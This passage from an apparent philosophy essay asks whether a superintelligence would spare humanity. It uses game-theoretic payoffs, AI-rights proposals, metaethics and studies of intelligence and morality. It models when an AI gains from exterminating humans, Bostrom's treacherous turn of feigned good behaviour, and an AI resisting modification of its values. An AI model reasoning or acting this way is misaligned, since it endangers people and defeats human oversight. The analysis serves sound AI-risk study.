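1. Staying honest is worth R in every period, which adds up to R/(1 − δ).
2. Cheating is worth T now and P in every later period, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ).
3. Honesty is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).
4. Rearranging gives δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the condition is δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating is worth 5 + 9 = 14. Even two completely selfish parties can have a good reason to keep their promises as long as they expect to keep dealing with each other.

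### When the victim can't retaliate

If a machine exterminates humanity, it never gets the low payoff P, because nobody is left to punish it by refusing later deals. Suppose that coexisting with us gives the machine a payoff of 3 in every period and controlling everything alone gives it 5. At a discount factor of 0.9, coexistence is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 and sole control is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. The machine therefore gains from killing us whenever its losses from doing so are less than 20.

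A more patient agent has more to lose by cheating in the repeated trade, but more to gain by killing in the extermination example, because it gives more weight to the later periods of sole control. At a discount factor of 0.99, coexistence is worth 300 and sole control is worth 500, so the machine would accept any loss below 200 to gain sole control.

The risk of failure could still deter the machine. If a failed attack left it with nothing and a successful one involved no losses, it would attack only if its chance of failing was below 40 percent, since a 60 percent chance of getting 50 is worth 30. Humans might be able to keep the risk at 40 percent or more for a machine about as capable as we are. A superintelligence would be much better at finding a plan that we could not stop.

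Hume described a similar imbalance of power in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice, they could own nothing against our will, and their only protection would be our compassion and kindness.

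Hume thought that animals were plainly in this position. He added that Europeans, given their great superiority over American Indians, had been tempted to imagine that they stood above them as humans stand above animals, and had cast off justice and even humanity. The Europeans were capable of compassion, but it gave the Indians little protection. A machine with no compassion would lack even that reason to treat us gently.

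Cannon doubts that a superintelligence could last long without responding to the evolutionary pressures that he thinks have made humans kinder. But those pressures acted on people who needed one another. If several superintelligences had to live together, similar pressures might make them kinder to each other but not to us, much as people learned to trust their neighbours while still eating pigs.

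### Gains from trade

The extermination example assumes that the machine would be better off without us. If trade with humans raised the value of coexistence above 5 a period, the machine would be worse off killing us, even if it suffered no losses in doing so. Salib and Goldstein point out that we could still have something to sell to a mind that was better than us at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage.

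Suppose that in an hour a machine can design 100 computer chips or inspect 10 warehouses, while a person can design one chip or inspect one warehouse. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to inspect a warehouse it could design 10 chips, while the person could design only one. If the machine gives her five chips to inspect a warehouse for it, it ends up five chips ahead and she ends up four ahead. The more valuable the machine's time becomes, the more it can gain by leaving such jobs to people.

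The example shows that trading with people is better for the machine than ignoring them, but the machine could also take what they have. A person needs food, land and energy. If the machine could use the same resources to run a copy of itself that inspected 10 warehouses an hour, it would get more inspections by replacing that person. Horses could still pull carts after the lorry was invented, but farmers stopped keeping most of them once their work was worth less than their feed.

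Salib and Goldstein compare peaceful trade between unequal partners to the relationship between predators and the small fish that swim safely into their mouths to clean their teeth. The predator has no other way to get its teeth cleaned. Our safety would likewise depend on providing something the machine could not get more cheaply elsewhere. We might do so for years, while the machine still relied on people to run mines, power stations and chip factories. It is harder to believe that we could do so for a superintelligence that can build its own robots.

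### Stronger observers

A superintelligence might also worry that something stronger is watching. Bostrom notes that it could not rule out the existence of other superintelligences and might suspect it was living in a computer simulation run by one. If so, killing us could be disastrous for it.

Even a small suspicion that an observer would punish killing could be enough to deter the machine. Suppose, as before, that sole control is worth 50 to the machine and coexistence is worth 30. Suppose also that killing has no downside unless an observer punishes it, which would leave the machine with −1,000. If p is the probability of punishment, the expected value of killing is 50(1 − p) − 1,000p, which is less than 30 once p is above about 1.9 percent.

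But the machine would also have to guess what the observer wants. An observer that valued paperclips might punish it for leaving us alive. Mercy would be the safer choice only if the machine thought an observer was more likely to punish killing than restraint. It might have some reason to think so if it suspected that humans were running the simulation to test it, but it would then also have a reason to look for signs that the test was over. Bostrom thinks such possibilities could substantially qualify his thesis in ways that nobody yet fully understands. They are therefore a reason to be uncertain about what a superintelligence would do, but not much of a reason to expect mercy.

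### Rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein propose changing the law to make peace advantageous. They focus mainly on "moderately powerful" systems, which are roughly as capable as humans, could do us great harm and would run a real risk if they attacked. At present, AI systems are property. If a company finds that a system's goals differ from its own, it has the legal right to delete or reprogram the system. A system that wants to achieve its goals therefore has a reason to disable humans first, and humans who foresee this have a reason to act even sooner.

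They model this as another prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs a thousand times those in the trade example. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If one side attacks a peaceful opponent, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. The victim of an attack can't retaliate later, so the prospect of future dealings does not protect anyone as it does in ordinary trade.

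Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. Courts can enforce small deals like this, and each deal leaves both sides with a reason to make another. A peace treaty would not solve the problem, because if the AIs broke it there might be no courts left, and perhaps no humans to sue them. A legal right not to be shut down would not be enough either, since AIs could not trust humans to keep honouring it as the machines became more capable.

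On Salib and Goldstein's figures, each side gets 3,000 from leaving the other alone and another 3 from every trade. Peace is then worth more than a surprise attack after 667 trades, if future gains aren't discounted. Salib and Goldstein expect many billions of agreements. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it from fraud or violence, whereas threats would do very little to deter an AI that already expects to be deleted.

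The proposal is promising for machines that need a working human economy, but even then it would not guarantee peace. A side that expected an attack would get 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by doing nothing, so mutual fear could start a war that neither side wanted. And if humans expected the machines to become unbeatable in ten years, they would have a reason to attack while they could still win.

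The calculation also treats the 5,000 from an attack as a one-time gain. A superintelligence that could run mines and factories by itself would go on producing after we were gone, as in the extermination example, and that output might be worth more than anything it could earn by trading with us. Salib and Goldstein accept that some systems may be so powerful that they need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking. They hope that comparative advantage will keep many superintelligent systems out of that group. A right to make contracts with us would be worth very little to the systems in it.

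### Prudence and moral regard

Kant described a shopkeeper who charges children the same price as everyone else because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He has no concern for the children and would overcharge them if he were sure nobody would find out. A superintelligence that spared us out of prudence would be in the same position, and it would be much better than the shopkeeper at working out when it could harm us without consequences.

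Bostrom warns that such a machine could behave well for a long time and then "instantly take a sinister turn" when its situation changed. It would not need to acquire a new goal or become less rational. Years of good conduct would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards, because a machine that cared about us and one that was waiting for its situation to change would both have behaved well.

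Self-interest could also leave many people unprotected. If a machine needed a million engineers, it would have a reason to keep them alive, along with anyone they refused to work without. It would have no such reason to feed people too old or ill to work, unless their deaths would cause trouble.

A machine with moral regard for us would value our survival in itself. In the extermination example, sole control is worth 2 more per period than coexistence, so a machine that valued our survival at more than 2 per period would spare us even if it would lose nothing by killing us. If it valued our survival at only 1 per period, coexistence would be worth 40 in total and sole control 50, so it would still kill us whenever it would lose less than 10 by doing so.

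## Moral truth, moral knowledge and motivation

A machine that spared us only out of self-interest would stop when its interests changed. If the argument from moral truth is right, our protection would be more lasting, because a superintelligence would spare us on the grounds that killing us is wrong. Häggström's Moral Realism Tall Order contains most of what this argument needs. It holds that moral truth exists, that it can be known, and that whoever knows it is compelled to act on it. He remarks on how benign a universe would be if all three claims were true, since its laws would allow matter to form intelligent beings and also guarantee that every sufficiently intelligent one strove for the good.

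Häggström doubts that we live in such a universe but takes the possibility seriously. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), he examines moral realism as one of four possible sources of weakness in Bostrom's account of AI goals. He thinks we should give the Tall Order a probability above zero, which lowers the risk from superintelligence without removing it.

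### Are there moral truths?

Most people who condemn slavery think it was wrong even in societies where nearly everyone approved of it. If they are right, its wrongness did not depend on what anyone thought or wanted, just as moral realists claim. Realism would also explain why two people who disagree about eating meat usually think one of them is mistaken, unlike two people who disagree about the taste of olives. And some moral claims, such as that it is wrong to torture a child for fun, seem more certain than any philosophical argument against them.

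This certainty is weaker evidence for realism than it seems. Häggström cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who is as sure as the realists that one mustn't stomp on babies, but thinks that putting "it is true that" in front of a moral claim does little more than emphasize it.

J. L. Mackie gave the best-known argument against realism in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He accepted that people mean to state objective truths when they make moral claims, but he thought there were no such truths. One of his reasons was that objective values would be unlike anything else we know of. Someone can know that a kettle is boiling and not care. But Mackie thought an objective value would have "to-be-pursuedness" built into it, so that knowing it would both tell a person what to do and make them want to do it, whatever they had wanted before.

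Realists can reply that we already accept something equally strange. It seems true that we ought to believe what the evidence supports, whether or not we want to. They can also deny that moral facts have any motive built into them. Perhaps moral facts are ordinary facts about what makes lives go well, and people can know them without being moved to act. This second reply may defend the existence of moral truths, but it doesn't help humanity, because it gives up the built-in motive that Mackie found incredible and that would make a superintelligence merciful.

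### Street's evolutionary challenge

Even if there are moral truths, we may have no way of finding them. Sharon Street, who defended the man indifferent to future Tuesdays, argued for this in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value. For example, parents who felt bound to look after their children left more descendants.
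2. If that influence had nothing to do with moral truth, it would be a great coincidence if it had led us there. Street compares this to letting the wind and tides carry a boat and hoping to land in Bermuda.
3. Realists could say that selection favoured people who grasped moral truths. But there is a simpler explanation, which is that caring for one's children spreads one's genes whether or not there is a duty to do it.
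4. So if moral truths don't depend on our attitudes, we have little reason to think that we know any.

Believing that a lion is near, by contrast, helps people survive mainly when a lion is near, so selection should favour people who get this right. Moral beliefs might have turned out very differently. Charles Darwin wrote that if humans had evolved in the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

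Street concluded that we should reject realism, but Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer drew a different conclusion in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012). They accept that her argument undermines many moral beliefs, such as the belief that we owe more to our relatives than to strangers. They think it does not undermine Sidgwick's principle of benevolence, because selection would hardly favour people who cared as much about strangers as about their own children. They argue that we can grasp this principle through reasoning, which evolved because it was useful but also lets us discover things that did not help our ancestors survive, such as advanced mathematics. They add that selection easily explains the appeal of egoism, and that this gives us a reason to trust benevolence over self-interest.

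This reply is good but incomplete, because the principle of benevolence requires us to promote everyone's good without specifying what is good. Freedom from pain is an obvious candidate, and natural selection easily explains why we think pain is bad. If that explanation undermines the belief, the principle loses much of its content. If it doesn't, perhaps our belief in special duties to our children can survive the same kind of explanation. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that we know pain is bad because we feel it, but a machine that felt nothing could not learn it that way.

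### Would a superintelligence know better?

A superintelligence would have some clear advantages over human moral philosophers. It could compare thousands of cases at once, notice inconsistencies that we miss, and predict more accurately who would suffer from a policy. It would have no children to favour. If we can recognise a few moral principles as self-evident through reason, a better reasoner might recognise more of them.

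But a superintelligence would have to start from somewhere. If it learned about morality from human writing, it would pick up the intuitions that Street distrusts. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that challenges like hers cause trouble for both stating and solving the problem of aligning AI with our values. A machine that learned nothing from us would avoid our biases, but its training might be no better. Rewarding a system for making paperclips has as little to do with moral truth as natural selection does, so Street could run the same argument against whatever the machine found self-evident.

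Bostrom suggests that high intelligence might not bring true beliefs in every area we would like. A contributor to *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of his thesis, points out that this suggestion is hard to refute.

Still, the machine would need to know only that it is wrong to wipe out humanity to make paperclips, not the answer to every hard question in ethics. If humans know this, a mind that surpasses us in virtually every domain should be able to learn it, if only by working out when our moral judgments are reliable. So the second premise is fairly plausible if we have any moral knowledge. If Street is right that there are no moral truths independent of our attitudes, the argument already fails at the first premise.

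### Internalism and the amoralist

The third premise says that knowing the moral truth would motivate the machine. Dung distinguishes two forms of moral internalism that might support it:

- Strong internalism: necessarily, if someone sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something, she has a reason or is motivated to do it.
- Conditional internalism: this holds only if she also meets some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational.

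Externalists think a moral judgment moves people only if they also have a suitable desire, such as a desire to do what is right. Internalism matters here only as a claim about motivation, because a machine could have a reason to spare us and ignore it.

Conditional internalism gives us little reason to expect a superintelligence to spare us. A machine need not be psychologically normal by human standards. It might be practically rational in the sense of having coherent preferences, but so is the paperclip maximiser. If practical rationality also means responding to moral reasons, we would first have to show that a superintelligence would be rational in that sense.

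Strong internalism is more promising and has some appeal. If a man says he ought to visit his sick mother but has no inclination at all to go, even when going would be no trouble, we suspect that he doesn't mean it. The usual objection is that there could be an amoralist, someone who understands moral claims and is not moved by them. An example would be a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives wise advice but doesn't care about doing the right thing.

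Dung points out that strong internalists don't usually deny that such a professor could exist, only that she is making genuine moral judgments. Perhaps she lacks the concept of wrongness, or uses "wrong" only to mean "what other people call wrong". Dung infers that strong internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what clever agents will do. It allows for a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine did not sincerely judge that killing is wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting".

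Similarly, it is a necessary truth that all bachelors are unmarried, but a bachelor can still get married. The necessary truth only implies that he no longer counts as a bachelor once he does.

If Dung is right, strong internalism secures the third premise but undermines the second. A machine that really knew killing was wrong would have some motive not to kill, but extreme intelligence would no longer guarantee that knowledge. A machine without it would be just as dangerous if we refused to call it superintelligent.

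### When understanding is what moves us

Dung's reply works against internalists who only make a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. Others make the bolder claim that understanding what morality requires can itself produce a motive. John McDowell defended such a view in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He thought that a kind person is sensitive to what a situation requires in much the same way as she is sensitive to what is in front of her eyes. Seeing that a friend needs comfort is enough to explain why she helps, without a separate desire to be kind. On his view, someone who is unmoved has not fully seen what the kind person sees.

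McDowell's view is a more serious challenge to Dung, who says that whatever keeps amoralists from making genuine moral judgments has nothing to do with their intelligence. If McDowell is right, there is something to understand that amoralists miss, and it would be odd if a superintelligence missed it too.

However, McDowell thought that people acquire this sensitivity through a moral upbringing, not by being clever, and he doubted that anyone could reduce it to rules that an outsider could learn and apply. A brilliant machine with no such upbringing might be able to predict what a kind person would notice and do without ever seeing the situation as she does, and it could use those predictions to deceive her.

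If a paperclip maximiser suspected that fully understanding kindness would make it kind, it would also have a reason to avoid that understanding, since becoming kind would change its goal. It could leave the study of human morality to a separate system that only answered its questions. But it might not see the danger in time. A machine that studied us closely to manipulate us could understand more than it intended, and if McDowell is right, it might then start to care. This is probably the strongest case for the third premise, but it depends on a disputed theory of motivation and on how the machine's mind works.

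### Why the moral motive should win

If strong internalism is true, a machine that sincerely judges killing to be wrong has some motive not to kill, but that motive might be weak. Dung notes that on many internalist views, other motives can override it.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser came to care about us enough to give up a million paperclips to save one person. Sparing all eight billion of us would then be worth 8 × 10¹⁵ paperclips to it. The Earth contains enough iron for more than 10²⁷ one-gram paperclips, over a hundred billion times as many. If the machine could not get that iron without killing us, it would take the planet apart even though it cared about us.

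Even if people ignore their moral judgments because they are weak-willed, a perfectly rational machine without that weakness might still kill us. Weakness of will means acting against one's own judgment of what it would be best to do overall. A machine that judged killing to be morally wrong, but judged making paperclips to be more important, would not be weak-willed if it killed us. A defender of the view that a superintelligence would spare us must therefore also claim that it would always rank morality first.

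Häggström builds this claim into his definition of internalism, which "compels" the agent to act as morality demands. His definition therefore covers the fourth premise as well as the third, and is much stronger than what most philosophers mean by the word.

### What metaethicists believe

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers about moral realism and internalism. Dung reports that among metaethicists, who specialise in the nature of morality, 65.35 percent accept or lean towards moral realism. In the same group, 41.18 percent accept or lean towards internalism and 44.80 percent favour externalism.

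Although both views are fairly popular, these figures don't tell us how many metaethicists hold the two together:

- If every internalist is a realist, 41 percent hold both.
- If the two groups overlap as little as possible, about 7 percent do, since 65.35 + 41.18 − 100 = 6.53.
- If the two views are unrelated, about 27 percent do, since 0.6535 × 0.4118 ≈ 0.27.

The true share is probably below 27 percent, because Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists. One can see why by considering three claims that can't all be true:

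1. Moral judgments are beliefs about moral facts.
2. Moral judgments can motivate people without any separate desire.
3. Beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a separate desire.

The third claim is Hume's view of motivation, which many philosophers find plausible. A realist who accepts it and thinks that moral judgments are beliefs has to give up the second claim, internalism. An anti-realist can keep both claims by saying that moral judgments are more like desires than beliefs. Anyone who defends the argument from moral truth by appealing to internalism has to reject Hume's view.

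Philosophers in general are divided in much the same way. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 62 percent of respondents favour realism. In PhilPeople's *Moral motivation*, 41 percent favour internalism and 39 percent favour externalism. The same source shows that, in similar groups of departments, support for internalism fell from 35 to 30 percent between 2009 and 2020, while support for externalism rose from 30 to 33 percent.

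These labels also cover a variety of views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* quotes the philosopher Crispin Wright, who thought someone who announces that she is a realist about ethics has probably "accomplished little more than to clear her throat". Many of the internalists surveyed may accept only a conditional version of internalism, and few are likely to think moral knowledge compels anyone to act. So probably even fewer metaethicists accept the whole Tall Order than accept both realism and internalism. A survey can't show which metaethicists are right, but it does show that the argument from moral truth relies on an unusual combination of views.

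### The superintelligent creationist

The best defence of the argument comes from an essay on an online forum. Its author thinks moral realism is about 85 percent likely and gives the orthogonality thesis only about a 50 percent chance of being true. The author expects a mind vastly smarter than any human to realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and then, because it would be rational, to pursue what is worth pursuing.

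People often support Bostrom's thesis by saying that we can easily imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser. The essay answers that we can just as easily imagine a mind that reasons superbly about everything except evolution, which it rejects. A few clever people are like this. But nobody expects a superintelligence to be a creationist, because a mind that is good at reasoning in general will apply that ability to biology too. The author sees no reason why ethics should be different. Humans have already used reasoning to overcome some of the desires that evolution gave them, and a machine might do the same with those it got from training.

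This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a paperclip maximiser is likely just because it is imaginable. Several readers objected that Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible. The author agreed that the real issue is how likely an intelligent machine is to be moral, which is also what matters most for our safety.

The comparison with creationism is less convincing. A machine that rejected evolution would make bad predictions about bacteria and fossils, but preferring paperclips to people need not lead to any.

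One commenter argued that moral realism does not imply that reasoning well leads to wanting the right things. The commenter compared all possible systems of belief to a giant spider's web with many centres, each a set of beliefs that fit together as well as possible. Reasoning takes a thinker along the strands to a nearby centre, but nothing marks the true one, and from most starting points a thinker might never reach it. The author replied that reasoning lets us grasp deep new truths as well as tidy up the beliefs we already have. Mathematics suggests that this can happen, but it is much less clear that it happens in ethics to someone who starts with no moral concern.

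Even if intelligence doesn't improve people's goals, education can make people better if they already care about others. A child who learns how much stealing hurts the victim may stop stealing because she doesn't want to hurt anyone. A paperclip maximiser that learned the same thing would have no such reason to stop.

The author's estimate of 50 percent also looks too high. If realism has an 85 percent chance of being true and the thesis is false only if realism is true, then the remaining steps must have a combined probability of about 59 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.85). These steps include knowing the moral truth, being moved by it and ranking it above everything else. The author still sees about an 8 percent chance that AI will end humanity and does not treat the argument as a reason to stop worrying.

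### An AI that is free to do wrong

In *Against Coercion* (November 2026), the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya takes a similar but more cautious position. The paper mainly proposes a social contract between humans and AI systems, but it also considers whether AI might come to share our values without one. Sekatskaya compares moral truths to mathematical ones. A correct proof is correct for humans, machines and extraterrestrials alike, so if moral truths are real in the same way, she sees "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about them. She does not call agreement certain, because it is unclear what the moral truths are or how anyone discovers them.

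Sekatskaya also stresses that recognising an obligation doesn't force an agent to meet it, since a free agent can break a moral law in a way that nothing can break a law of physics. Yet she then writes that if there are objective values and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt those values whether or not its designers want it to. Her own point about freedom counts against this, because if a free agent can know what is right and still do wrong, so could an AI with perfect moral knowledge. She may be assuming that a genuine moral agent already cares about doing right, but then we would need a reason to expect a superintelligence to be one.

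Sekatskaya has a more persuasive account of how a moral machine might stay moral. Just as Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him want to kill, most of us would refuse one that stopped us caring about babies. She thinks that an AI that truly identified with humane values would refuse to delete them, even if it could rewrite itself. She adds that this is unlikely to work if we treat the AI as a tool and threaten to modify it whenever it disobeys. But for the same kind of reason, a paperclip maximiser would refuse a pill that made it care about babies.

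## Intelligence and moral conduct in people

Philosophers disagree about whether knowing what is right makes an agent do it, but researchers can study how people behave. If more intelligent people, or people who know more about ethics, reliably behaved better, that would be some evidence that a more intelligent machine would behave better too.

### Intelligence and generosity

In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2023) used data on about 1.2 million Swedish men who took an intelligence test at 18 or 19, when they enlisted for military service. Official records from decades later showed whether each man gave to charity, whether he voted in the 2009 European election, and whether anyone in his household had an eco-friendly car.

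More intelligent men did more of all three. The table gives the relative increase in each behaviour for each extra standard deviation of intelligence (about 15 IQ points).

| Behaviour | All men | Within pairs of twins |
|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 41% | 26% |
| Voting | 30% | 11% |
| Having an eco-friendly car | 14% | 13% |

The last column compares the two men in each of 5,890 pairs of twins. Twins share many of their genes and usually the same parents, school and neighbourhood, so the comparison removes much of the influence of a privileged or public-spirited family. The associations shrink but do not disappear, and income and education explain little of what remains. This is fairly good evidence that intelligence itself makes some difference.

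The difference is small compared with everything else that affects generosity. About 17 percent of the men gave to charity, and each standard deviation of intelligence raised that figure by 7 percentage points, so intelligence accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in who gave. The records leave out small anonymous gifts and help for neighbours, and people can vote for selfish reasons.

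Studies of personality find a weaker link or none. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, combined 375 samples totaling about 330,000 people and found a correlation of −0.01 between general mental ability and agreeableness, the broad trait that includes compassion and cooperativeness. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) General mental ability had a correlation of 0.21 with compassion alone, but fluid ability, which is skill at solving unfamiliar problems, had a correlation of −0.05 with it. The 0.21 figure comes from just 17 samples, and in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* they warn that some of their results shrink when the largest study is left out.

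Other surveys also give little evidence that more intelligent people behave better. Clearer Thinking found that IQ had a correlation of 0.01 with the amount people said they gave to charity and −0.06 with the time they said they spent volunteering. Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates tested 1,320 adults and found that those with higher cognitive ability rated all six moral values in a standard questionnaire as less important, according to GOOD's *Smarter people tend to care less about moral values*. The six include care for others, but also purity and respect for authority, which many kind people reject. People who rate care as less important may also behave as well as everyone else.

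### Kindness and strategic skill

Someone who treats others well may care about them or may expect to gain from it. Economists can separate the two motives with a "dictator game", in which one person gets some money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger who can't respond. Elinder and Erixson reviewed experiments with this and similar games. More intelligent people gave more in some experiments and less in others, and in a few there was no difference.

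Results are more consistent when the same people play together repeatedly. *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) combined experiments from many universities in which students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, the American admissions test.

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos looked for the reason in experiments with 792 students, reported in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016). In the main experiment, they gave students an intelligence test, then invited the higher and lower scorers to separate sessions without explaining why. In these sessions, the students played a prisoner's dilemma for money. Two players who cooperated got 48 points each, and two who cheated got 25 each. If only one cheated, that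 player got 50 and the other got 12. After each round, the same pair had a 75 percent chance of playing another.

Both groups cooperated about equally at first. As the session went on, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 percent in the high-scoring group and stayed at about 40 percent in the other. The lower scorers more often cheated a partner right after both had cooperated, which gained them two points immediately but lost them many more in later rounds. In a different game, where breaking off cooperation brought no immediate gain, the two groups cooperated equally well.

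The high scorers seem to have been better strategists rather than kinder people. They punished cheats at least as often as the low scorers did. When the chance of another round fell to 50 percent, both groups cooperated little, except in one unusual session. The two groups also gave similar answers when the researchers asked whether they had cooperated because it felt like the right thing to do.

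High scorers can also become less cooperative when they know that their partner scored lower. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. In one version of a game in which players need to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome. The differences in intelligence between these students were small, but a superintelligence would know that its partners were much less able.

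Thinking harder does not seem to make people kinder either. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* combined 67 studies in which experimenters encouraged people to follow their intuition or to deliberate. Deliberation made people less cooperative when cooperating could not benefit them, but not when it might. Another meta-analysis, *Altruism, fast and slow?* (2020), found no overall effect of intuition on altruism. It is therefore doubtful that reflection makes people more selfish, but neither result suggests that it makes them more generous.

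### Do ethics professors behave better?

General intelligence might matter less for moral conduct than knowledge of morality. Professors of ethics spend their careers studying right and wrong, and other professors make a good comparison group because they are similarly educated and probably about as intelligent.

For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments about matters such as voting, giving to charity, donating blood and keeping in touch with their mothers. They also checked some of the answers against what people did, for example by looking up voting records and sending the professors emails that seemed to come from students, to see who replied. The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both of the other groups on any issue.

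The ethicists did have stricter opinions on some issues. About 60 percent of them said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19 percent of the professors outside philosophy. But 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, which was not significantly different from the percentages in the other groups.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. They too found that ethicists behaved no better on the great majority of issues. The exception was vegetarianism, where the German-speaking ethicists held stricter views about eating meat and also reported eating less of it.

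Moral arguments can sometimes change behaviour. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students to classes on the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity, and later obtained the campus restaurant receipts of 495 of them. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent among students who had discussed meat, and stayed at 52 percent among the others. A single reading and discussion had an effect, but the researchers could not tell whether the argument itself caused it or something else about the class, such as a video about factory farming.

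The studies of ethics professors mostly concern minor matters, and ethicists might have behaved worse if they had chosen another career. Still, if moral knowledge strongly affected conduct, people with decades of it should behave noticeably better than others, and they don't. A defender of the argument from moral truth could reply that ethicists disagree with each other and so can't all know the truth. But many of those who ate meat thought it was wrong, so they didn't lack the moral belief.

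### Can psychopaths tell right from wrong?

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose symptoms include a lack of empathy and remorse, manipulativeness and impulsive behaviour. Psychopaths seem to be real amoralists, people who understand morality but don't care about it. If they don't really understand it, though, they are weaker evidence that such a mind is possible.

Psychologists often test this understanding by asking people to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Most children think that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking out of turn is wrong only because there is a rule against it. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair reported that ten psychopaths in British secure hospitals did not make this distinction and treated both kinds of rule as moral. This was surprising because psychopaths supposedly don't care about morality,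 and Blair suggested that they were trying to impress the staff in the hope of being released.

In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and told them how many would be wrong even without a rule against them. The prisoners had to pick out those acts, so they gained nothing by calling everything wrong. Prisoners with higher IQs did better, which fits the idea that intelligence helps with moral competence. Total psychopathy scores did not predict performance, but prisoners with some particular features of psychopathy tended to do worse, so the result doesn't show that psychopaths' moral understanding is completely normal.

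A meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld (2018) found only small correlations between psychopathy and unusual moral judgments. Psychopathy has a clearer effect on conduct. *Take the Money and Run* reviews prisoner's dilemma experiments, including one in which students who scored higher on a measure of ruthless self-interest cooperated less and were less likely to return a partner's cooperation.

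An internalist could reply that the prisoners knew only which acts other people consider wrong, but someone can evidently know even that without caring about anyone.

### Railton's hypothesis

Peter Railton suggests, more hopefully, that moral and general learning depend on each other. An intelligent agent has to learn to notice things like a loose stair or a witness with a reason to lie, and that ability may have the same source as the ability to notice that someone is frightened. If so, moral responsiveness in an intelligent machine might be, in Railton's words (quoted by Dung), "not easily removed without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence".

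The hypothesis predicts that people who respond poorly to moral considerations should also learn poorly in other areas. There is some evidence for this. In 1986, Joseph Newman and David Kosson had prisoners learn by trial and error which numbers on a screen would win them money and which would lose it. Psychopaths responded to the losing numbers more often than other prisoners. But when the task involved only punishments and no rewards, they did about as well as the others. They seem to ignore warnings while pursuing a reward, which is a much narrower problem than a general inability to learn.

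The hypothesis also fits poorly with findings on the intelligence of callous people. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.07 between psychopathy and intelligence. Less intelligent people were slightly more likely to be callous, as Railton would expect, but charming and manipulative traits were associated with slightly higher intelligence. Stanek and Ones found a correlation of 0.01 between general mental ability and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for personal gain, and a correlation of 0.20 in three samples that measured fluid ability. If moral and general learning depended strongly on each other, clever manipulators should be rare.

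Railton could answer that even psychopaths have some moral responsiveness, and that an agent with none would be much less intelligent. This may be true of human children, who learn language and most of what they know from people they are attached to. The claim would be harder to defend for a machine that learned the same facts from text and did not need anyone's affection.

### Scientists and war criminals

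Scott Aaronson considers more serious wrongdoing than any in these experiments. He argues that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. He acknowledges that some professors were Nazis but describes most of them as mediocrities who resented better colleagues such as Max Planck and David Hilbert. He counts the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions.

Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark are difficult cases for him. Both had won the Nobel Prize in physics before they campaigned against Einstein's "Jewish physics" and supported Hitler. Calling them second-rate compared with Einstein sets the standard for greatness so high that only a few dozen people meet it. If their politics counts as evidence that they were second-rate, the argument is circular.

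People who doubt that intelligence brings morality point to intelligent and highly educated Nazis. The American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave an intelligence test to 21 of the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg. Their average IQ was 128, and Hermann Göring scored 138. Eight of the fifteen men who met at the Wannsee Conference in January 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates. Otto Rasch, who had two doctorates, commanded the unit that organised the shooting of more than 33,000 Jews at Babi Yar in two days.

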